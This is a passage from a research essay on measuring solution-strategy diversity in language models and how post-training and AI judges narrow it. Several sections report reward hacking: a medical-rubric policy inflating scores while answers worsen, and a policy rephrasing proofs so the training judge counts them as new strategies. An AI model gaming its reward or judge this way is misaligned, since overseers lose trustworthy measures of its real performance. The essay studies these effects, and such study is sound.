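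retention = |S₀ ∩ S₁| / |S₀|

They average this over the questions on which the base model found at least two strategies. A strategy counts as retained if it appears at least once in 128 attempts. One that the base model uses 1% of the time has only a 72% chance of appearing in a second batch of 128 from the same model, so retention can fall below 100% even if training removed nothing. A second batch from the base model would show how much of the shortfall is due to chance.

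Hu and colleagues define cover@n as the share of known human strategies for a problem that a model recovers in n attempts. The known strategies come from human write-ups, typically three to five per problem.

### Three short proofs

The odd-numbers claim shows how a surface measure and coverage can disagree. Here are three very short proofs:

1. Induction: "The sum of the first n odd numbers is n² because 1 is 1² and adding 2n + 1 to n² gives (n + 1)²."
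2. Induction in other words: "Check n = 1. If n terms total n², then one more term, 2n + 1, makes it (n + 1)²."
3. Telescoping: "The sum of the first n odd numbers is n² because the k-th is k² − (k − 1)² and the other squares cancel."

To compare two sets of two proofs, we can treat each formula as one word and count the pairs of neighbouring words (bigrams) in each set.

| Set | Shared word pairs | Distance | Strategies covered |
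|---|---|---|---|
| Both induction proofs | 0 of 34 | 1.00 | 1 |
| First induction proof and telescoping | 10 of 29 | 0.66 | 2 |

The two induction proofs share no word pairs, so by that measure they are as different as two texts can be. The set with two strategies looks less varied because the telescoping proof shares its opening with the first induction proof. The second induction proof shares no word pairs with the telescoping proof either.

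### How well the measures match human judgment

Lee and colleagues found the same reversal in real solutions. They chose four pairs of correct model-written solutions for each of 20 problems from MATH, a collection of competition-style problems. By their own labels, half of the 80 pairs shared an approach. Seventeen annotators then labelled the pairs without seeing those labels. Each pair received two independent labels, which agreed for 80% of the pairs, compared with about half expected from random guessing. Agreement was 91% in intermediate algebra, but only 67% in geometry and in counting and probability.

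The researchers settled the annotators' disagreements themselves and compared the judge with the resulting labels. GPT-5.2 matched 85% of them. It missed only two of the 64 pairs on which the annotators had agreed, so it matched just 6 of the 16 disputed pairs, about what guessing would achieve. The judge is therefore good at clear cases but unreliable on disputed ones.

Rewording alone distorted the measures based on word pairs and embeddings. Lee and colleagues paraphrased solutions without changing the approach, for example by writing y = mx + b as mx − y + b = 0. Both measures then placed solutions with the same approach further apart than original solutions with different approaches. Material that most solutions share, such as the restated problem and the format of the answer, had the opposite effect and made different approaches look similar. Both measures were much worse at separating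 approaches on problems where solutions had more words in common.

A larger test covered 469 problems and added Self-BLEU, distinct equations and Reasoning Path Divergence. Lee and colleagues compared sets of four solutions and checked how often each measure gave the higher score to the set with more approaches. All the measures did reasonably well at telling one approach from two, but much worse at telling two from three or three from four. In a separate test on pairs of solutions, Reasoning Path Divergence did no better than counting shared word pairs.

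A fall in one of these easier-to-compute scores can therefore indicate that a model now uses only one strategy. But a stable score is poor evidence that the model still uses several. Lee and colleagues found that some training methods kept wording varied while strategies disappeared.

### Making solutions more alike on purpose

In *PLDiv*, Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) tested measures of variety on 90 pairs of independently generated solutions, mostly to olympiad-level problems. Both solutions in each pair reached the same correct answer. In one solution of each pair, they replaced 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the steps with paraphrases of the matching steps in the other. GPT-5.6 wrote the paraphrases and checked that they kept the meaning. A good measure of variety should fall as more steps are replaced.

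Their own measure, PLDiv, comes from topology. It treats each step as a point and grows a ball around every point. Two different routes from the same problem to the same answer form a ring. At some distance b the balls link up all the way round, which creates a loop, and at a larger distance d they fill the hole. If the routes are nearly the same, the hole fills almost at once. PLDiv adds up the squared lifetimes of all such loops:

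PLDiv = ¼ Σᵢ (dᵢ − bᵢ)²

Another version tracks the gaps between clusters of points instead of loops. The table's last column shows how much of the variation in the share of replaced steps each measure could predict.

| Measure | Change after replacing all steps | Problems that followed the overall direction | Variation predicted (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct-1 | +0.5% | 52 of 90 | 0.00 |
| 1 − Self-BLEU | −17.9% | 66 of 90 | 0.11 |
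| Vendi score | −4.2% | 88 of 90 | 0.32 |
| PLDiv, gaps | −9.0% | 85 of 90 | 0.21 |
| PLDiv, loops | −59.5% | 86 of 90 | 0.56 |

The word-based measures did badly because a paraphrase contains new words. The Vendi score changed little, but in the right direction for almost every problem, so the size of the change alone is a poor guide to how good a measure is. The loop version of PLDiv explained the most variation, but still left 44% unexplained.

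The test is partly artificial, because a telescoping proof with half its steps replaced by steps from an induction proof is no longer a proof. A trained model is more likely to stop using telescoping altogether than to write such a mixture. The test also covers only two solutions merging into one, which is close to the easy comparison in Lee and colleagues' work. It is not yet known whether PLDiv can distinguish three strategies from four.

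### Comparing models with human solvers

Human solutions provide a standard that doesn't depend on what any model writes. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, took 80 problems from American mathematics competitions and sorted the solutions on the Art of Problem Solving website into 217 strategies. Pairs of human coders worked independently on 30 of the problems and agreed on 93.3% of their decisions (a kappa of 0.865, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

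They then asked four models to solve each problem in several distinct ways. Two AI coders matched the 924 resulting solutions to the human strategies, and people settled the 184 cases where the coders disagreed.

| Model | Distinct valid strategies | Share of the 217 human strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 184 | 69.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 152 | 59.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 151 | 59.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 110 | 46.1% |

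All four models answered at least 95% of the problems correctly when asked for a single solution, so accuracy was a poor measure of the range of strategies they could use. The gap was widest in geometry, where Claude recovered 30% of the human strategies and Gemini 64%. Together the models also found 50 valid strategies missing from the human collection.

The comparison puts the models at a disadvantage because it sets one reply from one model against the combined work of a community. Together, the four models recovered 80.6% of the human strategies. Repeated runs also helped, up to a point. On 20 of the problems, the best model had recovered 71% of the human strategies after three runs.

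The benchmark measures what a model can produce when asked for alternatives. During training, a model usually isn't asked for them, and a strategy it could list on request may never appear in its rollouts. Yang and colleagues also had no earlier versions of these models to compare, so their results can't show whether training caused the gaps.

### How finely to divide strategies

One of Yang and colleagues' problems asks how many towers of eight cubes a child can build from two red, three blue and four green cubes. They recognise two human strategies. One is to line up all nine cubes and ignore the last, and the other is to treat each possible colour of the leftover cube as a separate case. GPT-5.4 used what looks like a third, counting all possible colourings of eight cubes and subtracting those that use too many of some colour. Yang and colleagues code this as another form of splitting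 into cases, but a different researcher could reasonably call it a new strategy.

Judge prompts also differ in what they count as a distinct strategy. The prompt in *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL* (2026) lists a different equation setup or case analysis as a distinct approach, while Lee and colleagues' prompt tells the judge to merge equivalent reformulations of the same idea. Even under Lee and colleagues' rules, the picture proof of the odd-numbers claim is a borderline case. Their definition suggests separating it from telescoping because the viewpoint differs, but they also instruct the judge to merge when in doubt.

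The number of strategies counted can depend on how a judge divides them. In the study by Ju and colleagues, an AI judge found that all the solutions followed essentially one strategy for 58% of the 1,600 candidate problems. If that were right, only about 42% of the problems could have solutions with different strategies. But according to a second judge, the study's own measure found two different strategies for 53% of a random sample. Chance could explain part of the difference, but the two judges probably divided strategies differently.

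Comparisons between two models are safer if the same rule groups both models' derivations into strategies, though a coarse rule can still hide real losses. If a judge counts telescoping and the picture proof as one strategy, a model could stop using the picture proof without any change in its coverage.

### Problems with only one approach

Many problems allow no variety in approach. Lee and colleagues kept a problem only if GPT-5.2 could propose at least three distinct approaches that led a small model, Qwen3-4B, to the right answer. Only 0.7% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, passed, compared with 32.9% in MATH and 48.6% in the harder OlympiadBench. A study that averaged over all of GSM8K would find almost no variety before or after training, whatever the training did.

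These percentages depend on how the problems were filtered as well as on the mathematics. Lee and colleagues had already removed problems with very short solutions, which probably excluded many from GSM8K, and problems that Qwen3-4B solved less than 20% of the time. When they used a stronger model to check the approaches, 30 more problems qualified. To estimate coverage in training, they kept only those of these problems on which every version of a small model produced at least 16 correct solutions. This makes the estimates reliable but leaves out the hard problems, where an unusual strategy may be most useful.

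### Correct solutions and failed attempts

Counting only correct solutions makes the result depend on how one treats the failures that training removes, although the restriction seems sensible because varied nonsense isn't useful variety.

Suppose a model attempts a proof 16 times before training. Six attempts succeed by induction, two succeed by telescoping and eight fail. After training, 14 attempts succeed by induction and two by telescoping. Cov@4 falls from 1.79 to 1.45 because telescoping's share of the correct solutions has halved. U@4 rises from 1.33 to 1.45 because four attempts now contain more correct solutions on average. Both measures are right, since the model is as likely as before to succeed by telescoping in any one attempt, and all the improvement has come from induction.

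Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, found a similar reversal in 108 open-ended programming tasks. Models trained on preferences often looked less varied than models without that training on measures that ignored quality. They produced more variety overall when only valid programs counted, because more of their programs ran, but those valid programs differed less from one another. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) finds that the source of the narrowing depends on the task. On some tasks nearly all of it came from removing errors, and on others most of it came from correct outputs becoming more alike.

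cov@N is more relevant to whether AI judges narrow how models reason, because it isolates the mix of strategies among correct solutions. U@k is more useful to someone who wants several working solutions from a fixed number of attempts. Reporting both, along with accuracy, avoids most of the confusion.

The count also depends on how correctness is decided. Lee and colleagues check final answers, so a flawed argument that reaches the right number can count as a strategy. A judge that checked the reasoning would remove some of these arguments, but it would also remove valid strategies if it wrongly rejected unusual proofs.

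### Using a judge to study judges

The best available method for counting strategies relies on a judge, which is circular because the concern is that judges treat unusual solutions unfairly. A judge that doesn't understand an unusual proof might group it with a conventional one. The base model would then seem less varied than it is, and no one would notice if it lost that proof in training.

A judge can also count too many strategies. Suppose all 16 solutions use induction, but the judge mistakes each one for a new strategy 5% of the time because of its wording. If each mistake creates a separate group, the expected count is about 1.8. Training that makes the wording more uniform would reduce these mistakes, so measured coverage would fall even though the model had used only one strategy all along. A policy trained to increase the judge's count could exploit such mistakes, as Lee and colleagues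 saw when they used a judge's groups as a reward.

GPT-5.2 usually agrees with human labels on whether two solutions use the same strategy, with average agreement of 85%. But agreement could be much lower for rare strategies, which are the ones at issue here, and 80 labelled pairs from 20 problems are too few to tell.

Lee and colleagues repeated their analysis with a second judge, Claude Sonnet 5, which also matched 85% of the human labels. Their main conclusions held, but the exact counts were less stable. For the same trained model, GPT-5.2 counted an average of 1.52 strategies in 16 correct solutions, while Claude counted 1.76. A difference of 0.2 between two training methods could therefore depend on which judge is used.

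Two judges can also make the same mistake. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied judges that chose the better of two responses. If n judges have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, the agreement among them is worth roughly that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Ten judges, made from five open-weight models with two prompts each, had a correlation of 0.21 and were worth about 3.5. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were far more accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth only 1.4. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) had already found that more accurate models share more of their errors. Hossain and colleagues found much less overlap between frontier and open-weight judges, with a correlation of 0.07, but those open-weight judges were right only about two-thirds of the time.

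Using a different type of judge may not solve this. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and models built for making decisions made many of the same errors, though it could not rule out that some of these "errors" were really disagreements among the human raters. None of these studies asked judges to group proofs by strategy, so judges' errors may overlap more or less on that task. Still, Yang and colleagues found something similar when people checked a sample of the strategy labels on which both AI coders had agreed, and chose a different label in 15% of cases.

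For some tasks, strategies can be counted without a judge. Moussa and colleagues identify the strategy of a database query from its syntax tree, which a program can extract exactly. Shypula and colleagues treat two programs as different if they give different outputs on the same tests. Comparing outputs would not help with proofs, since induction and telescoping both arrive at n². Extracting structure could work for formal proofs, where a program can list the theorems each proof uses. But telescoping relies on induction, so someone would still have to decide how far to trace the theorems behind each proof.

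For ordinary written proofs, the best check is probably to have people label a sample of solutions from before and after training, without telling them which is which. The sample should include extra solutions from small groups, where a mistake by the judge matters most. Lee and colleagues paid about $7 to have GPT-5.2 sort up to 64 solutions to each of 150 problems. Having people label that many would cost far more, but a few hundred well-chosen pairs would show whether the judge's errors had changed during training.

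## How post-training changes the range of strategies

Developers turn a base model into a finished one in several stages, together called post-training. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce example responses. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it on pairs of responses, making the preferred one more likely relative to the other. Reinforcement learning usually comes last. A model can lose variety at any stage, so estimating how much of the narrowing an AI judge causes requires knowing how much happens without one.

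### Thirteen versions of Olmo 3

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, by Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, gives the most detailed account of the stages. It studies Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released a copy after each stage. Karouzos and colleagues compared 13 of these copies, each with about 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks that include mathematics, programming, summarization and story writing. They sampled 16 responses to each prompt and measured diversity mainly by the average embedding distance between responses.

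The copies belong to three lines trained from the same base model. Models in the Think line write a long reasoning trace before they answer, which they learned from about 2.3 million examples generated by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Models in the Instruct line answer directly, and their fine-tuning data came from a wider range of sources. Both lines were then trained with DPO and a variant of GRPO that uses verifiable rewards and no drift penalty. In the third line, RL-Zero, the developers applied reinforcement learning (RL) directly to the base model.

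The table shows how much diversity each stage added or removed, as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

| Tasks | Think: fine-tuning, DPO, RL | Think kept | Instruct: fine-tuning, DPO, RL | Instruct kept | RL-Zero kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | −62, −4, +4 | 38% | −38, −23, −5 | 34% | 93% |
| GSM8K | −64, −6, 0 | 30% | −39, +21, −37 | 45% | 95% |
| MATH, algebra | −63, +5, +1 | 43% | −10, −42, −9 | 39% | 95% |
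| MATH, geometry | −46, +3, +4 | 62% | −9, −42, +2 | 51% | 92% |

Nearly all of the Think line's loss of diversity occurred during fine-tuning, before any training on rewards or preferences. The Instruct line's fine-tuning started from the fine-tuned Think model. Diversity had already fallen by 62 points, then recovered by 24 when the developers fine-tuned the model again on broader data, leaving a net loss of 38 points. So fine-tuning can restore diversity as well as reduce it. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that the Think line narrowed so much because its examples came from only two teachers. This is plausible, but they did not test it by changing only the number of teachers.

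The 93% for RL-Zero may be high because the training did not change most of these models' accuracy much. The base model solved 56% of GSM8K problems on the first attempt, and the RL-Zero versions solved between 50% and 61%, while the final Think model solved 93%. The type of reward also seemed to matter, since the version trained on instruction-following kept 99% of the base model's diversity on average and a version trained on programming kept 88%.

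Reinforcement learning also had a small average effect in the other two lines, but the Instruct model lost 37 points on GSM8K at this stage, more than either line lost to reinforcement learning on any other task. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to the reward concentrating probability on the most common correct strategy. If they are right, an answer check can remove a lot of variety from a model that still has some.

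To test whether writing a reasoning trace limits variety, they also made the Think models answer without one. On GSM8K, the final model's accuracy fell from 93% to 75%, but its diversity hardly changed (0.051 with the trace and 0.052 without). The narrowing therefore comes from the trained weights, not from writing the trace.

### Lost errors and lost variety

Some of the loss in diversity came from the model making fewer mistakes, which can make its responses more similar without removing any strategy.

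To separate the two effects, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity on six tasks with checkable answers, first among all responses and then among only the correct ones. On GSM8K, diversity among all responses fell from 0.172 in the base model to 0.051 in the final Think model. Among correct responses, it fell from 0.135 to 0.050. The drop among correct responses was therefore 0.085, about 70% of the overall drop of 0.121.

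The paper calls this remainder genuine narrowing and puts its share of the loss at 83% for IFEval, a test of following formatting instructions, 57% to 64% for the three mathematics tasks, 38% for the programming test MBPP and less than 10% for HumanEval, another programming test. These shares depend on the method of calculation. Comparing the base model directly with the final Think model, using the averages in the paper's table, gives about 70% for each of the mathematics tasks and 65% for MBPP. By either calculation, more than half of the loss in mathematics was among correct solutions.

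The comparison may also mix different sets of problems, because variety can be measured only on problems with at least two correct responses. In geometry, 23% of the base model's attempts were correct, against 51% of the final Think model's, so the Think model's average probably includes harder problems. If harder problems allow more varied solutions, the real narrowing was larger than it appears.

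### What the embeddings leave out

These results don't directly measure the range of strategies a model considers. For the Think models, Karouzos and colleagues removed the reasoning trace and measured only the final answer. A model might try telescoping in its trace, switch to induction and write up only the induction proof. It would then look as narrow as a model that never considered telescoping. The base model had no separate trace, so the comparison is between its whole response and the Think models' final answers. Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure the diversity of reasoning paths.

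Embeddings are also a weak guide to strategy, as Lee and colleagues showed with paraphrases, and the Vendi scores in the Olmo study have the same problem. The base model's correct GSM8K solutions scored 1.7, and the finished models scored between 1.3 and 1.6 on most of the checkable tasks. Eight induction proofs in different words could score 1.6, so even the base model's score doesn't show that it used two strategies.

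A third limit is the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely words. Karouzos and colleagues used 0.6 for every model, although the base model's recommended setting is 1.0. The lower setting reduced the base model's measured diversity by 11% on average. It also makes rare choices rarer, so a strategy the base model used occasionally might not have appeared among the 16 samples.

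### Did judged preferences narrow the Instruct line?

The Olmo study suggests a possible link between AI judges and lost diversity. The preference data for the Instruct line included pairs in which a GPT model had chosen the better response. The Think line's data had no such pairs and came from Delta Learning, which pairs a stronger model's response with a weaker model's. DPO then reduced diversity by 23 points in the Instruct line and by only 4 in the Think line.

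The Think line may have lost less diversity during DPO because it had less left to lose. It entered DPO with 38% of the base model's diversity, while the Instruct line entered with 62%. This doesn't fully explain the averages, because the Instruct line also lost a larger share of what it still had (37%, compared with about 10% for the Think line). But the results for individual tasks support this explanation. In the Instruct line, DPO removed another 45 points on average on the six tasks where fine-tuning had removed less than 25, and about 8 on the seven where fine-tuning had removed more than 45.

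IFEval comes closest to a fair comparison because both lines reached DPO with about half of the base model's diversity. During DPO, the Think line fell 7 points from 55%, and the Instruct line fell 5 points from 49%. The judged pairs made no visible difference on this task, but one task isn't enough to draw a conclusion.

The GSM8K results are hard to explain by judges' preferences alone. DPO increased the Instruct model's diversity on GSM8K by 21 points, and reinforcement learning then reduced it by 37. DPO reduced diversity by 42 points in both algebra and geometry. A consistent preference for conventional derivations should not narrow the range of strategies in two kinds of mathematics and broaden it in a third, unless the embeddings were picking up something other than strategy.

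The two sets of preference data also differed in that the Instruct line's was larger, included conversations with several turns and came from models with reasoning traces turned off. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the state of each model after fine-tuning explains the difference in DPO losses better than the preference data do. The task-by-task results are consistent with this. Isolating the judge's effect would require running DPO twice from the same fine-tuned model on the same pairs of responses, with a judge choosing the winners in one run and another method in the other.

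### Narrowing in individual solutions

In 2025, Dang and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B, a small model, for ten passes over 30,000 reworded problems and solutions, and saved copies along the way. As fine-tuning continued, the model's GSM8K solutions became more alike on all three measures, which compared final answers, sequences of arithmetic operations and embeddings. Later copies put most of their probability on a single line of reasoning for each problem.

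The operation sequences reflect strategy more closely than embeddings do, at least for word problems. But Dang and colleagues counted wrong solutions along with right ones, so some of the lost variety consisted of errors. The narrowing came from training the model to imitate examples, without rewards.

They found a surprisingly simple way to recover pass@k, which had peaked early in fine-tuning and then fallen. They averaged the weights of an early copy and a late one:

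w = (w_early + w_late) / 2

The averaged model had better single-attempt accuracy than the late copy in many of their tests, and it regained almost all of the lost pass@k. When they continued training with GRPO on an answer check, the averaged model also improved more than either copy, with less data. Pass@k is only indirect evidence that strategies came back, but the result suggests that how varied a policy is at the start of reinforcement learning affects what it can learn during training.

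Lee and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on reinforcement learning, because they counted strategies among correct solutions. They trained two base models, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, using GRPO for 100 steps on problems from MATH, with eight rollouts per problem. The reward came from a small language model that checked whether each final answer matched the known one. This model was given only the extracted answer, or the last 300 characters if the solution had not marked one, so the method could hardly have affected the reward.

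To measure coverage, they sampled 64 solutions to each of 150 problems at temperature 1.0 and estimated the number of different strategies among 16 correct solutions.

| Model and measurement | Strategies before GRPO | Strategies after GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 3B model, main run | 2.302 | 1.786 |
| 3B model, average of three runs | 2.302 | 1.707 |
| 3B model, 200 steps instead of 100 | 2.302 | 1.450 |
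| 3B model, Claude Sonnet 5 counting | 2.129 | 1.791 |
| 7B model | 1.956 | 1.761 |

Coverage can't fall below 1, because 16 correct solutions must use at least one strategy. Counting only strategies beyond the first, the smaller model lost 40% of them in the main run (from 1.302 to 0.786) and the larger one lost 20%. The smaller model's coverage of 1.79 after that run can still mean that a second strategy was rare on most problems. If a problem had exactly two strategies, the rarer one would make up about 9% of correct solutions at that coverage, and less than 4% at 1.45, the figure after 200 steps.

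The fall in the 3B model is well established for this set-up. It appeared whichever judge counted the strategies, and the three runs had a standard deviation of only 0.091. The 7B result is less certain because Lee and colleagues repeated only the 3B training. If 7B runs vary as much as the 3B runs, the drop of 0.195 is only about two standard deviations. Some of the lost strategies may also have been flawed arguments that happened to reach the right answer, so losing them would do no harm.

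*Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) also found less variety in the kinds of solution Qwen2.5-3B produced after training with three answer-checked objectives in five domains, using five random seeds. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) measured the share of distinct equations among correct solutions from a small Qwen2.5 model. After GRPO, this share fell from 0.59 to 0.38 on GSM8K and from 0.42 to 0.32 on MATH-500, a 500-problem selection from MATH. It fell less on the harder OlympiadBench, from 0.48 to 0.44.

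The equation scores probably exaggerate the narrowing. Training produces more correct solutions, and a larger set repeats more of its equations, so the share of distinct equations falls even if the mix of strategies stays the same. This could also help explain the small fall on OlympiadBench, if training added fewer correct solutions there. Coverage avoids the problem by always comparing the same number of correct solutions.

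Substantial narrowing can therefore happen without a judge. In the 3B model, 100 steps of training on correct answers removed about half a strategy per problem. If a policy trained on a judge's scores lost the same amount, there would be no reason to attribute the loss to the judge.

### The missing comparison

Researchers could measure how much of any narrowing comes from the judge by training copies of one policy on the same problems, rewarding some with an answer check and others with a judge's quality score, and counting the strategies each copy uses. No published study seems to do this, although one may exist, since work on judge-based training is appearing quickly. Lee and colleagues included a judge in the reward, but used it to reward variety rather than quality.

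In *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026), researchers trained one model on a reward model's scores and another on a set of rules that compared its responses with reference answers. They sampled five responses per prompt on five open-ended benchmarks and calculated Self-BLEU, which rises as responses share more wording. Self-BLEU was 23.7 for the instruction-tuned model, 23.9 with the reward model and 24.0 with the rules, so neither reward noticeably reduced the variety of wording. However, the rules did not check whether answers were correct, and the tasks had no strategies to count.

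*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, by contrast, found far fewer distinct answers to open-ended requests after training on a learned reward model. Learned rewards therefore coincided with severe narrowing in one set-up and almost none in the other, though the two were measured differently. Without a comparison run on the same requests that used answer checking as the reward, neither result shows what the learned reward contributed.

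Some evidence suggests that rubric-based training makes models' outputs less varied. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) trained models on creative writing and found that entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next words, fell steadily when the rubric was fixed. Changing the rubric during training kept entropy higher. The paper interprets the fall as mode collapse, but entropy can also fall because the wording becomes more predictable, even if the range of strategies stays the same. There was also no comparison run trained on checked answers, so the result doesn't show whether a fixed rubric lowers entropy more than answer checking does.

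*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows how strongly a rubric can shape a policy. It trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions with a judge that checked each criterion separately and added up the points. The model's score on rubrics of this kind rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on physician-written criteria not used in training fell from 54.1 to 26.0, and its answers became four times as long. When told only that a baby had a fever, the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both physician criteria for the case.

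Training lowered the score on the physicians' criteria partly because of the way the reward added up points. Before training, the researchers edited the model's answers and found that naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. When they grouped the same criteria and gave points only for meeting a whole group, the score on the physicians' criteria fell by about a third less after training.

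A rubric for proofs could create a similar incentive if it gives partial credit for steps in the official solution. Under the seven-point induction rubric, a policy can earn two points for checking n = 1 and stating the inductive hypothesis, without completing the proof. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* did not test for this effect, and listing more items in a medical answer is not a change of strategy.

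*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) used a reward that would suit the missing experiment well. It starts with a program's check and adds a bonus, α, when the response has passed and a judge's score exceeds a threshold:

reward = check + α × (1 if the response passes and the judge's score is above the threshold, otherwise 0)

The study applied this to instruction-following, where the bonus generally improved judged quality. This is unsurprising because the same judging prompt supplied both the bonus and the quality measure. For mathematics, the check would compare final answers and the judge would grade the method. Setting α to zero gives the ordinary answer-checked run, so the two runs would differ only in whether the judge can reward one correct solution more than another. If induction proofs meet the threshold more often than telescoping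 proofs, the policy should shift towards induction faster in the run with the bonus.

The experiment would need repeated runs. If coverage varies between runs as much as it did for Lee and colleagues' 3B model, three runs with each reward would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of nearly 0.3 strategies. Ten runs with each would have the same chance of detecting a difference of about 0.12. The plain answer check reduced coverage by about 0.5 strategies, so three runs might not detect a judge that increased that loss by half, to about 0.75.

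The starting model matters too. A policy with little variety left, like the fine-tuned Think model, would probably barely narrow further under either reward, and the researchers could wrongly conclude that the judge was harmless. A base model, or a model fine-tuned on several correct solutions to each problem, would be a better choice. The origin of the fine-tuning data would also be worth checking, because if a developer had used a judge to select the example solutions, the judge's preference could have removed telescoping before reinforcement learning began.

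## Rewarding variety, with and without a judge

If training on checked answers makes telescoping rarer, a developer could give a correct solution extra reward when few other rollouts for the same problem share its strategy. This requires grouping the rollouts by strategy, which a judge can do. Two studies from 2026 used a judge this way, and their results seem to conflict.

### Smaller advantages for common strategies

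Hu and colleagues call their method Uniqueness-Aware RL. The policy writes eight solutions to each problem, and a separate check scores each one for correctness. A larger model from the same family then acts as judge, reading all eight and sorting them into groups. Its prompt for mathematics separates solutions "only when their overarching strategies are completely distinct". The algorithm works out the usual GRPO advantage for each solution and divides it by a power of the group's size:

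new advantage = (GRPO advantage) / f^α

f is the number of rollouts, right or wrong, in the solution's group, and α is a setting between 0 and 1. With α = 0, the method is ordinary GRPO.

Suppose four of eight attempts at the odd-numbers claim are correct, so GRPO gives each correct attempt an advantage of +1 and each incorrect one −1. Six attempts use induction, and three of those are correct. Of the other two, one is a correct telescoping proof and one is a failed attempt by another method.

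| Rollouts | α = 0 (plain GRPO) | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three correct induction proofs (f = 6) | +1 each | +0.41 each | +0.17 each |
| One correct telescoping proof (f = 1) | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Three faulty induction proofs (f = 6) | −1 each | −0.41 each | −0.17 each |
| One faulty attempt by another method (f = 1) | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Under plain GRPO, the correct induction proofs have a combined advantage of 3, compared with 1 for telescoping. With α = 1, the induction proofs' combined advantage falls to 0.5. In general, α = 1 makes a strategy's total advantage equal to the average advantage of its rollouts. That average depends on how often the strategy succeeds, not on how often the policy tries it. This removes much of the head start that common strategies have in Sinha and colleagues' model.

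The formula does little for a rare strategy that the policy can't yet carry out. A failed attempt at such a strategy keeps its full penalty, while a failed induction proof in this example gets only a sixth of the penalty. The formula also has no effect on problems that the policy always solves, because every advantage is then zero.

Hu and colleagues summarise pass@k in one number, AUC@K, which is the average height of the pass@k curve from k = 1 to K. The table shows AUC@256 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 as judge.

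| Test | Before this training | Plain GRPO | Uniqueness-Aware RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, a competition exam | 0.302 | 0.273 | 0.335 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, mathematics | 0.291 | 0.273 | 0.291 |
| OlympiadBench, physics | 0.322 | 0.304 | 0.347 |
| Medical cases | 0.682 | 0.686 | 0.690 |

Plain GRPO lowered the score on three of the four tests. Uniqueness-Aware RL avoided all three losses and beat the starting model on two of those tests. With a newer policy, Qwen3-8B, Uniqueness-Aware RL had only a small lead over other methods for sustaining exploration. Its AUC@128 on the Humanity's Last Exam questions was 0.264, compared with 0.258 and 0.261 for two other methods. These tables give no margins of error.

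Pass@k doesn't measure how many strategies a model uses, so Hu and colleagues also checked how many known human strategies for 20 AIME problems appeared among the correct solutions in 32 rollouts. The trained model covered more of them than the untrained model on four problems, and the two tied on the other 16. Coverage rose from two of five strategies to all five on one geometry problem, and from one of four to three of four on a counting problem.

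This is encouraging but weak evidence that rewarding rarity preserves strategies. The comparison didn't include a plain GRPO model, so we can't tell what the judge's grouping contributed. The trained model also probably solved these problems more often, which gave it more chances to show a second strategy. Even if the leader on each of the four problems were random, the same model would lead on all four one time in eight.

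### A gain that an outside judge did not find

Lee and colleagues tested a similar idea on the Qwen2.5-3B base model, which had lost strategies under plain GRPO. They gave the judge's instructions to an open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which sorted the correct rollouts into groups during training. Each correct rollout earned a bonus that shrank as n, the number of correct rollouts in its group, grew. They tried three formulas, shown here for six induction proofs and two telescoping proofs.

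| Formula | Bonus for each induction proof | Bonus for each telescoping proof |
|---|---|---|
| Square root: 1/√n | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| Smoothed square root: √(3/(n + 2)) | 0.61 | 0.87 |
| Linear: 1/n | 0.17 | 0.50 |

After 100 training steps, the strategies among 16 correct solutions were counted twice, once with the Qwen judge used in training and once with GPT-5.2, which had played no part in the reward.

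| Training | Strategies, GPT-5.2 counting | Strategies, Qwen counting | Pass@1 | Pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.302 | 2.031 | 15.2% | 60.3% |
| Plain GRPO | 1.786 | 1.702 | 27.8% | 64.4% |
| Square-root bonus | 1.426 | 1.657 | 29.7% | 65.0% |
| Smoothed square-root bonus | 1.499 | 1.786 | 29.4% | 64.3% |
| Linear bonus | 1.492 | 1.708 | 29.5% | 66.2% |

According to GPT-5.2, all three bonuses left the policy with fewer strategies than plain GRPO did. With the square-root bonus, coverage fell 38% by GPT-5.2's count but only 18% by Qwen's. GPT-5.2 counted more strategies than Qwen in the untrained model and the plain GRPO model, but fewer in every model trained on Qwen's bonus. With the square-root bonus, this reversal appeared within the first few steps measured.

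Lee and colleagues conclude that the policy learned to write solutions that only the Qwen judge considered different. Suppose all eight rollouts prove the odd-numbers claim by induction, but one is phrased in terms of the recurrence S(n) = S(n − 1) + 2n − 1, which n² also satisfies. If the judge puts this proof in its own group, its square-root bonus is 1, while the other seven get 0.38 each. A real telescoping proof would have earned no more. Rephrasing an induction proof is also easier than finding a new proof, and less likely to introduce an error that forfeits the bonus.

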